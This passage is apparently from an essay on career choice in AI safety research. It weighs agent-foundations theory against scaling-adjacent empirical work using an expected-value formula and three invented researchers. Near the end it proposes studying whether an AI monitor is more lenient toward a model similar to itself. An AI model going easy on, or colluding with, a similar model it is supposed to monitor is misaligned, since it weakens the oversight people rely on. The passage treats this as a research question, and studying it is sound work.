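The next table makes one change at a time to the original example. Results are per 10,000.

| Change | Theory | Scaling-adjacent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.7 | Theory |
| The person is three times as productive in experiments as in theory | 1.4 | 2.2 | Scaling-adjacent |
| Scaling-adjacent work does harm worth 0.2 per person | 1.4 | 0.5 | Theory |
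| Harm cancels 60% of the benefit of a successful theory | 0.6 | 0.7 | Scaling-adjacent |
| Theory's g is 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Scaling-adjacent |
| Theory's g is 0.01, but handoff raises it to 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Theory |
| The person has an even chance of leaving the field halfway through, and a theorist has no other useful skill | 1.1 | 0.7 | Theory |

**Personal fit** multiplies the result. Before fit is counted, theory comes out twice as valuable as experiments, so experiments are the better choice for anyone who would be more than twice as productive in them as in theory. Differences this large are common among people trained in only one of the two.

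**Harm through faster capabilities** works differently in the two fields. Suppose a thousand empirical researchers together raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points by helping companies build more capable models sooner. The average share per person is 0.2 in 10,000, which must be subtracted from the benefit whether or not their field matures. A 7-point increase would cancel nearly all the benefit. The average is misleading for an individual, because someone who audits models probably does much less harm than someone who makes assistants more useful. Theory does most of its harm if it succeeds, and it loses its lead if that harm cancels half its benefit.

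**Handoff** raises g if a half-finished theory lets people direct AI researchers who can complete it. That can make theory a sensible bet even for someone who expects advanced AI soon. But the AI researchers also count toward N. If they did the work of a thousand people in agent foundations, N would be 1,050, and one more person would add less than 0.1 in 10,000 even with g at 0.05. A theorist who expects a handoff should therefore try to finish the most useful definitions and test cases before it happens.

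**Career capital** matters when a person may have to leave. A theorist who has a 50% chance of leaving halfway through, and nothing useful to do afterwards, loses a quarter of the expected result. A theorist who learns to program well enough to move into experiments recovers about 0.2 in 10,000. An experimenter who can move to another safety team loses nothing.

Dewey had a related reason to prefer other safety research. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks in depth, and he thought MIRI's theory was much less useful for this. If most of the value of one person's scaling-adjacent work also came from adding to their number, the direct 0.7 would be less than half the total, which would eliminate theory's lead. However, he was writing in 2017, when far fewer people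 had this knowledge, so one more such person probably adds less now.

### Weaknesses of the formula

A field may be small because able people looked at it and decided it was unpromising. Dewey treated neglect both as evidence against the theory and as a reason to fund it. This is consistent, since the evidence lowers P while the small field lowers N. But his 10% already allows for the lack of support among AI researchers, so subtracting for that again would count it twice. MIRI closed its team later, which calls for a further adjustment. This adjustment belongs mainly in g, because MIRI's stated reason was lack of time.

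Defining a field narrowly can also make it look neglected. Perhaps two people work on how an agent should reason about the $10 it won't take. With N = 2 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 36 in 10,000. It is a mistake to keep the same P and g for such a small part of the field, because solving that one problem would matter much less than having a mature theory of agents.

The inputs are so uncertain that the results for the two options overlap almost completely. For theory, if P is between 0.05 and 0.15, g between 0.005 and 0.05, and N between 26 and 71, the result ranges from 0.05 to 4.2 in 10,000. For scaling-adjacent work, if P is between 0.3 and 0.7, g between 0.02 and 0.10, and N between 500 and 3,000, the result ranges from 0.03 to 2.0 in 10,000.

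With this much room, a person can justify almost any choice they already wanted to make. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that calculating marginal impact made alignment researchers less rational, because the future could go so many ways that they could always find one that favoured their choice. He contrasts this with MIRI's early approach. In 2015 Soares described MIRI's deconfusion research as guided by the question of what researchers still couldn't solve even if the problem were far simpler. That question helps someone choose a research problem, but it doesn't help them decide whether to be a theorist. Writing down P and g before calculating the result, and asking someone who prefers the other field to do the same, partly guards against rationalisation.

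Returns may not follow a logarithm either. Suppose the theory needs one crucial idea and each of 50 people searches for it independently. If together they have a 28% chance of finding it, each has about a 0.66% chance, and a newcomer adds 0.47 percentage points. Multiplying by a P of 0.10 gives 4.7 in 10,000, more than three times the logarithmic estimate. If the theory instead needs a long series of ideas, each building on the last, extra people do little to shorten the series, and a newcomer may add almost nothing. MIRI's history fits this second case somewhat better, since the problem of options not taken held up functional decision theory, and logical induction didn't solve it.

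### A whole field and one person

The best split of the example's 1,050 researchers is the one where an extra researcher would add the same amount in either field. In this formula, that happens when N is proportional to P × g. The product is 0.005 for theory and 0.05 for scaling-adjacent work, so about 95 people should work on theory and 955 on scaling-adjacent work. If theory's g is 0.01, the best number of theorists is only about 21, and more than half of the current 50 should leave.

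In the optimistic case, the best split has room for about 45 more theorists, and they should be the people whose advantage in theory is greatest. Someone who is average at theory and excellent at experiments should keep doing experiments, even if the field needs more theorists.

Other people may be doing the same calculation. If 100 experimenters all moved to theory because it looked twice as good, theory would have 150 people and one more would add 0.5 in 10,000, compared with 0.8 for scaling-adjacent work. Too many would have moved, even though each would have been right to move alone. A graduate can allow for this by estimating how many similar people are about to join and adding them to N.

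A funder has another reason to support both fields. Dewey thought a small group was enough to find out whether the theory applied to advanced AI, so he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow. A funder can also afford many failed projects if one succeeds. A person who cares only about doing the most good can accept the same odds, but someone who also needs a salary has good reason to be more cautious, because they have only one career.

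### Three people

A fit of 2 means that a person would achieve twice as much as a typical newcomer. The next table shows results per 10,000 for three invented people, with their invented fits in brackets. It lists theory twice because the results for theory depend so much on g.

| Person | Theory, g = 0.05 | Theory, g = 0.01 | Mathematics on trained networks | Scaling-adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
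| Doctoral student in logic | 2.9 (2) | 0.6 (2) | 2.3 (1.2) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Programmer with a mathematics degree | 0.7 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.5) | 1.9 (1) | 1.1 (1.5) |
| Philosopher working on decision theory | 2.9 (2) | 0.6 (2) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.4 (0.5) |

#### The logic student

She is very good at proofs but has hardly ever programmed. Her fit of 2 for theory is the average of 3 and 1, which she considers equally likely. She plans a six-month trial, which she will count as a success if she proves a small new result that survives criticism. She puts her chance of success at 60% if her true fit is 3 and 20% if it is 1.

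By Bayes' rule, success would raise the chance that her fit is 3 from 50% to 75%. Her expected fit would then be 2.5, and her result for theory 3.6 in 10,000. Failure would lower the chance to about 33% and the result to 2.4 in 10,000, about the same as for mathematics on trained networks. The drop is small because even a strong theorist often fails to prove anything new in six months.

If she thinks g is 0.01, she could expect 0.7 from theory after a successful trial and 0.5 after a failed one. Both are far below the 2.3 she could expect from mathematics on trained networks. Since no outcome of the trial would make theory her best option, she should spend the six months on something like debate theory instead. She would learn about her fit from the trial but little about g, so she needs to think about the deadline first.

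#### The programmer

Even with g at 0.05, pure theory would beat mathematics on trained networks only if he were nearly three times as good at theory as he thinks. A trial in pure theory is therefore unlikely to change his decision. His choice is between mathematics on trained networks and ordinary experiments. He could test it by training a small transformer on a process with known hidden states, finding the transformer's belief states, and then trying to explain a case where the method fails.

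If he finds an explanation and can prove something about it, he might raise his fit for this work to 1.5 and the result to 2.9. If he gets the code running quickly but can't do the mathematics, his fit might fall to 0.5 and the result to 1.0, slightly below the 1.1 he could expect from ordinary experiments. The g of 0.05 for this kind of mathematics is also a guess. If it is 0.01, his result before the trial is only 0.4, and he should take an experimental job.

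#### The philosopher

She already knows that she is good at decision theory, and her university pays her, so her research costs safety funders nothing. If she left, her department might replace her with somebody who has no interest in AI. She doesn't know whether a P of 0.10 is right for her own line of work.

She could spend three months with a colleague who programs, testing whether an AI monitor is more lenient towards a model it considers similar to itself. If they find a clear effect and a developer changes its choice of monitor because of it, she might double P for this line of research, which gives 5.8 in 10,000 if g is 0.05 and 1.2 in 10,000 if g is 0.01. If they find no effect, she might halve P, which gives 1.4 or 0.3 in 10,000 for the same values of g.

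Even in the worst of these cases, retraining to work on the mathematics of neural networks would gain her only about 0.2 in 10,000, before counting the years it would take. She should probably keep her job whatever the result of the trial. But the trial could change what she works on, because a negative result would be a good reason to stop studying cooperation between similar models and try another problem, such as threats.
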